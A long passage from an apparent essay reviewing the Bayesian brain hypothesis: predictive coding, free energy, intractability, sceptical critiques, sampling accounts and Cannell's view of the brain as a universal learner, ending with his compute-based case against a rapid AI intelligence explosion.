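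The same errors drive learning. After each apple, the network moves its prior mean slightly toward the latest estimate, so a run of small apples would gradually lower the mean. It raises a variance when the errors are larger than that variance implies, and lowers it when they are smaller. With many features, the rules in Friston's original model break the restriction, because the right change in one connection depends on the strengths of connections elsewhere. Bogacz fixes this by adding inhibitory neurons to the circuit.

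In a full model these circuits form a hierarchy. A higher layer might represent the kind of fruit, and its estimate supplies the prior mean for width in the layer below. If that estimate changes from "apple" to "plum", the prior mean drops and most of the error disappears. Each layer gets its priors from the one above, and the system learns these priors from experience, as Helmholtz thought people did.

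The simplest version of the algorithm finds only the peak of the posterior curve. In Bogacz's example, an animal judges the size of a piece of food from the light it reflects, which grows with the square of its size. The network finds the peak of the exact posterior, at a size of about 1.6, but no node represents the rest of the curve, which is lopsided. Bogacz thinks it reasonable to assume that the brain often represents only the most likely values, and he cites binocular rivalry as a case. If so, a brain could run predictive coding and still not fit Knill and Pouget's hypothesis, which requires it to represent distributions.

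### Variational free energy

Exact Bayesian inference requires the evidence, meaning the total probability of the input added up over every hypothesis. When many unknowns interact, the sum has far too many terms. Variational inference is a standard way around this. Researchers in machine learning had borrowed it from physics by the end of the 1980s. The method chooses an approximate belief, q, from a manageable set and adjusts it to reduce the variational free energy, F:

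F = KL(q ‖ posterior) − log(evidence)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is another name for the relative entropy in Lloyd's proof. It is zero when q matches the posterior and positive otherwise. The evidence depends on the input and the model but not on q. So for a given input, changing q to lower F lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount, which is why lowering free energy counts as approximate inference.

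The formula seems to need the posterior and the evidence, which are exactly what nobody can compute. But the posterior is the joint probability of hypothesis and input, divided by the evidence. Substituting this makes the evidence cancel:

F = average over q of log [ q(hypothesis) / p(hypothesis and input) ]

Anyone with a generative model can calculate this version, because the model supplies the joint probabilities.

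Mann, Pain and Kirchhoff (2022), in *Free energy*, illustrate the method with a cat. It is in the kitchen and meowing 40% of the time, in the kitchen and purring 20%, in the bedroom and meowing 10%, and in the bedroom and purring 30%. Its owner, in another room, hears a meow. By Bayes' rule the probability that the cat is in the kitchen rises from 60% to 40/50, or 80%. Free energy gives the same answer. It is the sum of two penalties, one for moving away from the prior and one for explaining the meow badly. In bits, they come to:

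| Belief that the cat is in the kitchen | Penalty for leaving the prior | Penalty for explaining the meow badly | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (the prior) | 0 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 80% (the posterior) | 0.13 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0.74 | 0.58 | 1.32 |

Someone who sticks to the prior ignores the meow, and becoming certain would read too much into it. F reaches its minimum of exactly 1 bit at 80%. This is the negative logarithm of the evidence, since the evidence is 1/2 here because half of the cat's sounds are meows. Information theorists call this negative logarithm the surprise of an observation. F can never be lower than the surprise, because the divergence is never negative. Friston (2010), in *The free-energy principle*, defines free energy as an upper bound on surprise. Free energy here is a purely statistical quantity, unrelated to how much energy the brain consumes.

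Predictive coding is one way to lower free energy. If q is a single best guess, F equals half the sum of the squared errors, each divided by its variance, plus a constant. For the apple, this half-sum falls from 2 to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.425 over the first three steps, and ends at 0.4.

### From free energy to a literally Bayesian brain

Predictive coding is a proposed mechanism that the brain may not use. The free energy principle is much more general. As Mann and colleagues recount, Friston argued in 2003 that the visual cortex contains a hierarchical generative model and minimises free energy. By 2006 he was claiming that minimising free energy is almost everything the brain does, and by 2012 that it is almost everything any biological system does.

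Hohwy bases his literal reading on the free energy principle. An organism survives only if it stays within a limited range of states, as a fish must stay in water. These states are the probable ones for that kind of creature, so staying alive means keeping surprise low over time. An organism can't calculate surprise directly, but it can reduce free energy, which is an upper bound on surprise. Reducing free energy brings the brain's current hypothesis closer to the true posterior. A process that starts with a prior, takes in evidence and arrives at the posterior is performing inference, at least implicitly.

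Hohwy concludes that "Bayesian" describes the brain about as literally as "pump" describes the heart. The heart is a pump even though no single heart cell is one, and the brain can likewise be Bayesian without its neurons knowing any equations. Hohwy thinks the argument also explains why the brain uses a rule that mathematicians devised to describe rational belief, since any system that keeps itself within its expected states must behave this way.

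Calling the heart a pump, however, describes what it does and leaves open how it does it. A steel pump is just as literally a pump. If "Bayesian" works the same way, Hohwy's conclusion is closer to the computational claim than to Rahnev's realism about what is physically in the brain. Hohwy also believes that the brain's machinery works by reducing prediction error, but that belief needs evidence from neuroscience, which an argument from the need to survive can't provide.

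An organism may also survive without doing much inference. Free energy is the divergence from the posterior plus the surprise, and an organism can keep the surprise low by choosing where it lives. An animal that never leaves a dark burrow receives very predictable input and hardly has to update its beliefs. The principle allows for this, because in active inference organisms act to make their input match their expectations. Friston's theory also treats preferences as expectations, and the neuroscientist Eelke Spaak criticises this for conflating expectations with desires.

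Spaak (2021), in *The “Bayesian” brain, with a bit less Bayes*, also questions whether the brain has to infer hidden causes at all. A nervous system only has access to its own observations. In Spaak's account, its basic task is to track how probable different observations are, so that it can encode common ones efficiently and act to bring about conditions that favour survival. If an animal's observations cluster around some value, then on a standard Bayesian account its brain infers the mean and spread of a hidden source. Spaak replies that the brain may only have learned which observations to expect, and that the hidden source may be the scientist's way of describing this. He accepts that Bayesian inference is the optimal way to update such expectations, but he disputes the generative model of hidden causes, which Friston, Clark and Hohwy all regard as central.

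Hohwy answers the complaint that real brains look too messy to perform Bayesian inference. He argues that if the brain's model mirrors the causes of its input, and those causes interact in tangled ways, the brain's wiring should be tangled too. This makes his disagreement with Yudkowsky difficult to settle by looking at the brain, because Hohwy can interpret the parts that Yudkowsky considers makeshift and unrelated to inference as a faithful model of a messy world.

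### Does the free energy principle rule anything out?

The most common complaint about the free energy principle is that no observation could count against it, because modellers are free to choose an organism's generative model, including how many layers it has and what the organism expects. If an animal seeks out danger, they can give it a model in which it expects danger. As Mann and colleagues describe the worry, scientists can't confirm or refute models that could in principle explain every possible state of affairs.

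Friston accepts that nobody could falsify the free energy principle. He compares it to Hamilton's principle of stationary action, from which physicists derive equations of motion. In his view, scientists can only ask whether a particular system conforms to the principle. He considers predictive coding and the Bayesian brain to be ordinary hypotheses that evidence can support or undermine. The philosopher Mel Andrews goes further and, according to Mann and colleagues, holds that the principle is a set of mathematical tools that is neither true nor false of the world.

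Mann and colleagues compare the mathematics of free energy to Hamilton's rule in evolutionary biology. Under that rule, natural selection favours a gene for helping relatives roughly when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the cost to the helper. Biologists can prove the rule within a mathematical model without observing any animals, but they need fieldwork to learn whether it explains the behaviour of a particular species of bee. Similarly, the mathematics of free energy could be correct and still reveal nothing about whether the visual cortex uses prediction errors.

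This defence saves the principle from refutation, but if the principle is only a tool, Hohwy can't use it to show that brains must perform inference. If it is instead a factual claim about all living things, it needs evidence, and the success of predictive coding as a model of vision is not evidence about bacteria or plants. Mann and colleagues point out that the claim about biology in general rests on mathematical proofs rather than on an established body of modelling, and that some recent work casts doubt on how widely those proofs apply.

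Specific hypotheses derived from the framework can fail, at least in theory. Some philosophers use the framework to explain allostasis, the way bodies prepare for needs before they arise. Mann and colleagues write that this explanation would be wrong if allostasis turned out to work by reinforcement learning, in which an organism repeats what has brought it reward. But they add in a footnote that reinforcement learning is sometimes treated as compatible with free energy minimisation, in which case that discovery would not refute the explanation. Predictive coding is easier to test, because recordings from neurons could contradict its claims that some neurons carry errors while others carry estimates, and that the error signals shrink when a stimulus becomes predictable.

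### The problem of intractability

Another objection, which applies to every formulation of the Bayesian brain, is that Bayesian inference may take too long. In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij consider the task of finding the most probable explanation. The input is a set of observations, a set of hypotheses that could each be true or false, and a network of probabilities connecting them. The output is the most probable combination of true and false hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

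There are better methods than checking every combination, but the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method exists. If they are right, a brain made of slow neurons could not solve every case within such a time either.

Defenders of Bayesian models usually reply that the brain only approximates the answer, but Kwisthout and colleagues object that approximation alone does not help. It is also NP-hard to find a combination whose probability is close to the maximum, or one whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, however low. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, describes inference as intractable in general, whether it is done exactly or by sampling, in which an algorithm draws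 random possibilities and counts how often each occurs.

Clark thinks a major virtue of predictive coding is that it makes Bayesian inference tractable. It does in the apple example, where there is one unknown and the posterior has a single peak, so following the errors leads straight to the answer. In a richly connected model, comparing a prediction with an observation is still easy, but deriving the prediction can be NP-hard, and so can finding the best revision of the hypothesis. Finding the answer can take a long time even when the error is small.

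Variational methods are fast because they restrict q, often by treating the unknowns as independent or by assuming bell curves, and this can produce badly wrong beliefs. Suppose an apple has disappeared, and either Anna or Ben ate it, but not both, with equal probability. A mind that had to treat "Anna ate it" and "Ben ate it" as independent could not express "one or the other". If it gave each a probability of 50%, it would also give a probability of 25% to both having eaten the apple, which is impossible, and its free energy would be infinite. Its free energy is lowest when it is certain that Anna ate the apple and Ben didn't, or the reverse. That is the best belief available to it, but it is completely overconfident. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian models of cognition show that we are epistemically rational*, rejects the idea that the mind approximates Bayesian rationality, arguing that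 it misuses the notion of approximation. This objection seems too sweeping for the example of the apple's width, but it is reasonable for cases like this one.

Kwisthout and colleagues offer a better reply in defence of the Bayesian brain. Fast algorithms exist for restricted kinds of problem, and the researchers suspect that modellers who find their approximations quick and accurate have been working on such problems without saying so. One such restriction is bounded tree width, which roughly means that the network of dependencies is close to a branching tree, with few loops. An algorithm's running time can then grow steeply with the tree width but only in proportion to the number of variables. If each unit of width doubles the work, a network with 35 yes-or-no variables and a width of 3 takes about 2³ × 35 = 280 steps, whereas trying every combination would take about 34 billion. The brain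 could be Bayesian wherever its models have this structure. Kwisthout and colleagues support Bayesian modelling and want modellers to state such restrictions and test whether they hold.

The literal view is therefore most believable for tasks such as judging size or distance, where relatively few quantities interact and evolution has had a long time to find a suitable model. It is least believable for open-ended reasoning, in which almost any fact might bear on any other. Claims about superhuman intelligence matter most for this kind of reasoning, and the proofs apply to computers as much as to brains. If a computer searched by trying every combination, making it 1,000 times as fast would let it handle only about ten more yes-or-no unknowns in the same time. Finding a model with a simpler structure could help far more than the extra speed.

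## The view that Bayesian models describe behaviour without explaining the brain

A sceptic can accept that a Bayesian model predicts people's judgements of an apple's width almost perfectly and still deny that it explains them. Such a model combines a prior, a likelihood and a cost function, which sets the penalty for each possible error. Modellers call people near-optimal if they respond as the resulting ideal observer would. Sceptics think such a match reveals little about the brain, because modellers have too much freedom in choosing these three components and because non-Bayesian processes can produce the same responses.

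### What the sceptics accept

The psychologists Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, do not dispute that Bayesian methods are the best way to work out probabilities, but they question the methods' relevance to minds and brains. They distinguish "methodological" Bayesians, who use the ideal observer only as a benchmark, from "theoretical" Bayesians, who believe that the mind carries out or approximates Bayesian computations. They think a theory of how the mind works is Bayesian only if, in that theory, the mind stores priors as probability distributions, estimates likelihoods from incoming data, multiplies the two, and does this for at least some of the alternative hypotheses, however good its answers are.

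In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Jones and Love criticise research that tries to explain behaviour from rational principles without reference to psychological or neural processes. They call this Bayesian Fundamentalism and liken it to behaviourism, which also set mechanisms aside. They recommend a Bayesian Enlightenment that combines rational principles with mechanisms. Oaksford and Tenenbaum replied that Bayesian Fundamentalism does not exist, and that the field already studies algorithms and rigorously compares rival models. Bowers and Davis found few researchers who dismiss questions about mechanism altogether, which partly supports this reply. But they also found that Bayesian modellers rarely test their models against non-Bayesian ones.

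### Fitting the assumptions to the behaviour

Critics object that Bayesian models are too flexible, because modellers can choose the prior, the likelihood and the cost function after seeing the behaviour, and so can make almost any behaviour optimal. For example, a modeller can make any action optimal under any prior by setting the costs of all the other actions high enough. That is an extreme case, but less extreme choices can look quite reasonable.

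In the previous section, a woman judged an apple to be 2.2 inches wide in bright light. Her visual estimate was 2 inches, with a variance of 0.25, and her prior was centred around 3 inches. One modeller could explain her answer as that section did, assuming that overestimates and underestimates are equally bad for her.

Another modeller assumes that she considers all widths equally probable beforehand, so that her posterior is centred on 2, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.5. This modeller adds that underestimating the width costs her 1.9 times as much as overestimating it by the same amount. Perhaps she usually judges apples in order to pack them, and a box that is too small is useless. Her best answer is then the width at which the apple is 1.9 times as likely to be narrower as wider. On a bell curve that point is 0.4 standard deviations above the centre:

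2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 2.2

The two models also agree in dim light, where the variance of the signal is 4.

| Signal from the eye | Prior favours 3 inches, equal costs | No favoured width, underestimates cost more |
|---|---|---|
| 2 inches, bright light | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 inches, dim light | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 inches, bright light | 3.8 | 4.2 |

At light levels in between, the two models' answers to the 2-inch signal differ by about a tenth of an inch at most, which an experimenter could easily miss. They differ more for a larger apple, because the prior pulls her answer down towards 3 inches while the cost function still pushes it up. But either modeller can revise the model to fit her answer. If she says 4.2, the first can propose a separate prior for large apples, centred on 5 inches, and if she says 3.8, the second can propose that overestimates are penalised more heavily for large apples.

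Bowers and Davis think this happens in real research. Objects often seem to move more slowly when they stand out less from their background. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002) explained the illusion with a prior that favours slow speeds, and admitted they had no direct evidence for it. Other experimenters later found that fast objects often seem to move faster when they stand out less. Stocker and Simoncelli answered that a prior rising again at high speeds could fit such results.

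In football, goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball goes, yet nearly all of them dive early. Bar-Eli, Azar and Lurie (2009) argued that diving early is optimal once the goalkeeper's feelings are taken into account, since letting in a goal feels worse after standing still. Bowers and Davis find this plausible but point out that if goalkeepers had waited, the same kind of analysis would have led to the conclusion that waiting is optimal.

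Their example from reasoning is a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, K, 2 and 7, and people must decide which to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 2 on the other. The logically correct choice is the A and the 7, but people often choose the A and the 2. Oaksford and Chater showed that the popular choice is the most informative one if As and 2s are rare. To fit 65 other experiments on "if" statements, however, they had to assume that the things mentioned in the statements are common. Oaksford and Chater replied that people treat the rule as a conjecture in Wason's puzzle and as an assertion in the other experiments. That may be true, but it is an extra assumption about how people read the instructions and doesn't follow from Bayes' rule.

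Bowers and Davis concede that non-Bayesian models can be just as flexible. They single out Bayesian models because Bayesian modellers often claim that optimality leaves little to adjust. The criticism about flexibility most weakens the computational claim, that behaviour is close to the ideal observer's. If a modeller has tuned the ideal to match the behaviour, the match is no evidence that people perform well. In that case, the match doesn't support claims about algorithms or neurons either.

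### Different processes, same answers

Even a model with no adjustable parameters may reveal little about how the brain works, because another process could give the same answers (the same-output charge). For example, when the woman's eye indicates 2 inches, a memorised table with two entries, "2.2" for bright light and "2.8" for dim, would give the same answers as the ideal observer in both conditions.

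Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) told students a man's current age and asked them to predict how long he would live. They took the prior from real lifespans, so they could not adjust it to suit the students' answers. The answers often matched the Bayesian prediction, and the researchers concluded that people were not using heuristics (rules of thumb) that ignore priors. But Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) matched the data just as well with a program that based each prediction on only two remembered cases. Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) then ran new experiments in which the Bayesian model did better than the two-memory program.

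Bowers and Davis were not satisfied, because the two-memory program was never a serious theory of how people think. They suggested that students know that men live to about 75, and add a few years if the man is already 83 or 96. A rule like that gives sensible predictions without multiplying priors and likelihoods.

Critics who argue that other algorithms could produce the same output still accept that people perform well, so their objection does not challenge the computational claim. It undermines the inference from good performance to Bayesian algorithms, and the further inference to neurons that encode probabilities, but it does not show that either conclusion is false.

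### Measured priors and new tasks

Defenders can answer the flexibility charge by fixing the model's assumptions before they look at the behaviour. The lifespan study took its prior from public records. Körding and Wolpert (2004) created the prior themselves, by shifting the visual feedback people saw as they pointed at a target. The shifts varied at random around an average of 1 centimetre to the right, and people took into account both this pattern and how blurry the feedback was.

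Likelihoods can be measured too. In *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, the movement scientist Madhur Mangalam complains that researchers usually infer priors and likelihoods from the behaviour they are trying to explain. He includes a well-known study by Ernst and Banks (2002), in which people judged the height of a ridge by sight and touch. But according to Bowers and Davis, Ernst and Banks measured how reliably people judged the ridge with each sense alone, and used this to predict how well they would do with both. Mangalam's complaint therefore seems wrong about this study, although the same-output charge still applies to it.

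Testing a model on a new task addresses both charges. People who follow Bayes' rule should be able to adapt when an experimenter changes one ingredient and leaves the others alone, as in the garage example. The two-entry table gives no prediction for a medium light, while the model with a prior of 3 inches predicts 2.5.

Experiments on pointing show that such tests can reveal a heuristic. Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy (2003) paid people to touch a green region on a screen and fined them for touching red regions that partly overlapped it. In most cases the researchers could not distinguish people's performance from that of a model that maximised winnings. But the best place to aim always lay on an obvious line of symmetry. When Wu and colleagues (2006) arranged the regions so that the best place was far from any such line, performance fell sharply, which suggests that people had been using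 the symmetry as a shortcut.

A different defence is that optimality is only a benchmark. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, accuse Bowers and Davis of misdescribing why researchers build Bayesian models and how they use them. They say an optimal solution permits a "teleological explanation", which accounts for behaviour by what it achieves. A biologist can similarly explain the shape of a wing by how well it flies without saying how the embryo grows it.

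In a rejoinder, Bowers and Davis (2012) objected that this kind of analysis must assume near-optimal performance from the start, and that researchers then count a good fit as evidence of optimality. Their objection is sound when modellers have fitted the prior and loss function to the behaviour, but much weaker when they measured these separately. The benchmark defence avoids the same-output charge by making no claim about mechanism, so anyone who relies on it can't also cite good performance as evidence of a Bayesian brain.

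### Staying agnostic

Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, argue that the Bayesian approach is not simpler, more unifying or more rational than other explanations of how minds deal with uncertainty. Philosophers therefore have no reason to prefer it on those grounds to another theory that fits the data equally well. The paper also treats it as debatable whether the evidence favours the approach overall. It concludes that philosophers should remain agnostic about whether Bayesian models are true, and should not build theories of the mind on the assumption that they are.

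They argue against the kind of realism that Hohwy defends. Their agnosticism is about what the brain contains, so it applies to the algorithmic and implementational claims, and good evidence about mechanisms could resolve it. Someone can share this agnosticism and still use Bayesian models to predict what people will do.

Mangalam is harsher. He describes the Bayesian brain as a metaphor that scientists should by now have turned into a mechanism with identifiable parts, and he calls a metaphor that survives without becoming a mechanism a myth. He accepts Bayesian models as descriptions of tasks or summaries of behaviour. He also lists findings that would count against the hypothesis, including persistent departures from optimal behaviour in tasks where the experimenter has set the priors and likelihoods. But he counts only departures that noise, heuristics or approximation cannot explain,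 so defenders of the hypothesis can still make the excuses he objects to. A convincing test would require modellers to say in advance which approximation they expect and which errors it should produce.

### Doing the best with limited computation

Resource-rational analysis is an attempt to derive those errors. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), who set out the method, ask which way of thinking gives the best results after accounting for the time and effort it takes. A shortcut that is sometimes wrong can be the rational choice if a better answer would take too long to find.

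In *Bayesian Brains without Probabilities* (2016), Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater suggest that the brain draws samples. It brings hypotheses to mind one at a time, the more probable ones more often, and never calculates the probabilities themselves. A standard computer method shows how this could work. If a round, reddish thing is on the kitchen counter, the odds that it is an apple might be 3 to 1. When the current hypothesis is "something else", the method always switches to "apple", because it fits better. When the current hypothesis is "apple", it switches away one time in three. In the long run it spends three-quarters of its time on "apple", without storing the figure 75% anywhere. It still has to compare how well the two hypotheses fit, so it uses relative probabilities in some form.

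Suppose the sampler takes several draws, far enough apart to be independent, and goes with the majority. If each draw costs as much as 2 percentage points of accuracy, three draws are best:

| Draws | Majority says "apple" | Majority is right | Accuracy minus cost of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 62.5% | 60.5 |
| 3 | 84.4% | 67.2% | 61.2 |
| 5 | 89.6% | 69.8% | 59.8 |

A few draws can also mislead. All five will be "apple" 24% of the time, and someone who judged probability by counting draws would then feel certain that the answer was "apple". Sanborn and Chater use small samples to explain why people can be good at perception but poor at questions about probability.

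They abandon the claim that neurons encode probabilities, at least as Knill and Pouget put it, but keep a version of the algorithmic claim. Their proposal would hardly count as Bayesian by Bowers and Davis's four requirements, since the sampler need not store a prior as a distribution. Mangalam is blunter about sampling: "Show us the circuitry or concede it's just a metaphor."

The objection that different mechanisms can produce the same output applies to sampling too. If 70% of the cards in a deck have an A and the rest a B, the best strategy is to guess A every time, which is right 70% of the time. People tend to guess A on only about 70% of the cards, and so are right only 58% of the time. Someone who drew a single sample before each guess would do the same, but so would someone who always guessed whatever the last card was. Bowers and Davis show that a very simple neural network, which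 adjusts its connections only after a wrong guess, behaves almost like the second person. Some people guess A every time. A defender of sampling could say that they take more draws, but this gives the modeller one more thing to adjust, unless an experimenter controls the number of draws, for instance by limiting the time to answer.

If resource-rational analysis is right, people make some errors because thinking takes the brain time and energy, and a machine that needs less of both to compute need not make them. In the kitchen example, a machine that could take thousands of draws with almost no time or energy would be right nearly 75% of the time. To do better than 75%, it would need a better look at the counter or more knowledge of what people leave there.

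## The view that the brain is a general learning algorithm

The woman judging apples in the previous sections had a prior centred on 3 inches, which she must have learned from other apples. Jacob Cannell, an engineer, thinks that people also learn nearly all of their ways of thinking. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), he writes that "all significant mental algorithms are learned". If he is right, engineers who want a machine as capable as a person need only build a learning algorithm and train it.

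### One learner or many modules

Cannell's universal learning machine has a prior over the programs it might run internally, an initial measure of reward, and an algorithm that revises the programs as observations come in. He describes the revision as approximately Bayesian, although which programs gain weight depends on expected reward as well as evidence. The machine starts out nearly empty. In his account, a human baby has the machinery for learning and reward, a rough layout of the brain, and a small library of simple circuits that he compares to a computer's operating system. On this view, most biases in human reasoning are gaps in people's education, because better methods of thinking take time and effort to learn.

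Cannell uses "Bayesian" more loosely than Bowers and Davis would accept. He counts ordinary neural-network training as an approximate Bayesian method, although it ends with a single setting of the weights. His claim is about the algorithm brains use to learn, and it doesn't require neurons to encode probabilities.

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, defended almost the opposite view. They described the mind as "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs", each shaped by natural selection for a task such as recognising faces or choosing a mate. They argued that without inborn guidance, an animal would face a combinatorial explosion of possible actions. With ten options at each of ten steps, it would have 10 billion sequences to choose from, too many to try. They also argued that some lessons take more than a lifetime to learn. For example, an animal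 that mates with its sibling finds out too late, if ever, that the offspring tend to be unhealthy.

In a 2015 essay on thinking machines, Tooby denied that there is a master algorithm for general intelligence that would work if given more neurons or transistors. He thought minds become more capable by combining "idiot savants", each brilliant in its own domain.

Philosophers have questioned whether the arguments support so many separate programs. In *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, Samuels argues that a general reasoning mechanism with an inherited library of facts about particular domains would serve the purposes of evolutionary psychology just as well. Woodward and Cowie point out that selection can change one module at a time only if each has its own genetic basis, and they see no reason why evolution must produce modular minds. In Bayesian terms, Samuels's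 library is a prior. Cannell also allows an inherited prior, so the dispute is largely about how big the prior is and how much of it concerns particular tasks.

Cannell thinks the genome has room for only a small innate design for the brain. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, which can store 6 billion bits, while the brain has around 100 trillion synapses. Even one bit per synapse would require over 16,000 times the genome's capacity, so genes can't specify the connections individually. Genes could still encode many specialised circuits, since a strong chess program fits in less than a thousandth of the genome's capacity. Cannell admits that these considerations are hard to quantify.

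### Does Yudkowsky believe in evolved modules?

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell (2023) traces Yudkowsky's pessimism about AI partly to Tooby and Cosmides. Cannell argues that Yudkowsky learned from them to see the mind as inefficient "spaghetti code", and that he therefore expects an AI that rewrites its own code to become vastly more intelligent.

Yudkowsky's own writing partly confirms this. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Yudkowsky works within Tooby and Cosmides's framework, quotes them with approval, and calls intelligence "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". He accuses AI researchers of "physics envy", the hope that one simple process will explain the mind, and blames AI's earlier failures on the search for a single essence of intelligence.

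But Yudkowsky does not think the mind is mainly a set of tools for separate tasks. He compares its parts to the heart, which is specialised for supplying the body with oxygen rather than for one activity such as running down prey. People use memory and categorisation, for example, in every task. When a reader asked him about Tooby and Cosmides, he answered that they had gone slightly too far. People can learn a far wider range of new tasks than chimpanzees can, and he argued that no number of task-specific modules could explain the difference.

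Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected in the first reply to Cannell's 2023 post that its account of the inefficient mind misrepresented at least his own beliefs. He added that AI could surpass people in other ways, such as through huge data centres or faster hardware. When another reader pressed Cannell to name an essay by Yudkowsky that depended on evolved modularity, Cannell said he was tracing influences, not criticising a particular statement. Cannell is right about the influence but overstates the agreement.

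### Rewired ferrets and echoes in the visual cortex

Cannell thinks experiments on rerouted senses decisively refute the idea that regions of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, depend on complex inborn circuits for particular tasks. In Sharma, Angelucci and Sur's (2000) study of ferrets, surgery soon after birth removed the normal input to the hearing part of the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. Fibres from the eye grew in to replace that input, so the auditory cortex received signals from the eye as the animals grew up. Many of its neurons came to respond to lines at a particular angle, as neurons in the visual cortex do. Neurons that responded to similar angles lay near one another, though this map was less orderly than in a normal visual cortex.

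Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) tested whether such ferrets could see with the rewired cortex. They trained ferrets with only one rewired hemisphere to go to one spout after a sound and to another after a light shown to the normal hemisphere. When a light then appeared where only the rewired pathway could detect it, the ferrets went to the spout for light. They saw less fine detail this way than with normal vision, and Cannell suggests the crude surgery may be the reason.

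Some blind people find their way around by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Thaler, Arnott and Goodale (2011) recorded such clicks and played them to two blind experts in a brain scanner. The experts' "visual" cortex was more active when the recordings included the echoes, while their auditory cortex showed no such difference. Two people are a very small sample, but the result agrees with the ferret studies.

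The ferret experiments show that the input to a region of cortex strongly affects what the region does. They are weaker evidence for a universal learner, because the auditory and visual areas could have inherited similar circuits for finding patterns in sensory input, and the ferrets still had normal eyes to organise the signals. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone pointed out, in an email conversation published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that the whole cortex might share one learning rule without performing the same computation everywhere. Similarly, a single training method can produce very different computations within one artificial network. The ferret results are consistent with a common learning rule, but they don't show what that rule is or whether it approximates Bayes' rule.

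### What newborns can do

A foal can stand and walk within hours of birth. Human newborns are much less capable, but even they have some preferences. Johnson and colleagues (1991) slowly moved head-shaped boards in front of babies in their first hour of life and measured how far the babies turned to follow them. The babies turned further to follow a board with a simple drawing of a face than one with the features scrambled.

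Cannell replies that much innate behaviour depends on the brainstem and other old structures outside the cortex. He cites experiments in which researchers removed the cortex, which he says show that rabbits rely on it much less for movement than large primates do. He also denies that specialised regions in adults count against his view. Damage to one region can leave a person unable to recognise faces, but this would happen whether the circuit was innate or learned.

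These are reasonable answers, but they make his theory hard to test. He does not say how many innate circuits would be too many for a "small library", and he can attribute most newborn abilities to either the library or the brainstem. A complex inborn skill that depended on the cortex would be better evidence against the theory.

### Counting neurons

Cannell calls the human brain "just" a scaled-up primate brain. The best evidence for this comes from a counting method that the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped to develop. In 2009, she and her colleagues dissolved the brains of four men into an even suspension of cell nuclei, stained the nuclei and counted them in small samples. They estimated an average of 86 billion neurons, about as many as expected for a primate brain of that size. In rodents, unlike in primates, neurons become more thinly packed as the brain gets bigger,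 so a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh around 35 kilograms.

The human brain is therefore not an exception among primates in its number of neurons. But dissolving a brain to count its neurons destroys all evidence of how they were connected, so these counts can't show that people and monkeys use the same learning algorithm. Neuron counts also don't track intelligence reliably across species. One commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* says people have about 18 billion neurons in the cortex and elephants have fewer than 6 billion, which fits Cannell's view, but adds that orcas have more than people do.

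Another argument for a simple difference is that humans and chimpanzees separated only six or seven million years ago, which left little time for complex new machinery to evolve. The LessWrong post *neuroscience basics for lesswrongians* questions whether this makes human intelligence simple, since complex machinery may have evolved before the split. Yudkowsky's 2002 paper gives a similar account, in which complicated subsystems evolved for other purposes until evolution happened to combine them into general intelligence.

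### Why Cannell expects gradual progress

Cannell argues that evolution found similar solutions in several distant lineages, and that AI researchers rediscovered them within decades. He concludes that the algorithm behind intelligence, approximate Bayesian inference in neural networks, is fairly easy to find. What a learner can do with it depends mainly on the amount of computation used in training. He estimates that brains three times as large and childhoods three times as long gave people about ten times the training of earlier primates, which was enough for language.

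He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second. Over 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds, this comes to 10²³ operations, or up to 10²⁵ if each is equivalent to a hundred operations on a chip. He put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, at perhaps 10²⁵ operations and saw its abilities as confirmation of his theory. This is a loose test, because his range for the brain spans a factor of 100 and people disagree about how close GPT-4 came to human intelligence.

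Cannell's sequel, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), applies this reasoning to the intelligence explosion. If evolution and researchers have both searched widely and arrived at the same methods, there is probably no dramatically better one for an AI to find. Cannell also argues, on grounds of energy, that the brain's hardware is already efficient. To become much more intelligent, an AI would therefore have to train a successor with far more computation.

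Cannell estimated that all the high-end AI chips in the world at the time, fewer than a million, could perform about 10²⁶ operations a day. If human-level AI needs 10²⁶ operations and each further level needs ten times as many, training the next level would take all those chips ten days. If human-level AI needs only 10²⁴, the next two levels would together take just over a day. Cannell thought it unlikely that an AI could gain control of so many chips and use them efficiently together, but he accepted that more chips would change the estimates. So even on his assumptions, how fast AI could improve depends heavily on how many operations human-level AI needs, which he knows only to within a factor of 100.

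The argument from convergence is also weaker than it looks, because "approximate Bayesian inference" covers methods that can need very different amounts of data and computation. Evolution and engineers could both have found good methods without finding the best one. Cannell estimates that a human lifetime contains the equivalent of about 10 billion tokens of thought, and that GPT-4 may have trained on a thousand times as much. He explains the difference as a trade-off, since with the same amount of computation a developer can train a brain-sized model on one lifetime of data or a much smaller model on far more. The difference could also mean that the brain has a better algorithm.

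### Byrnes and the missing algorithm

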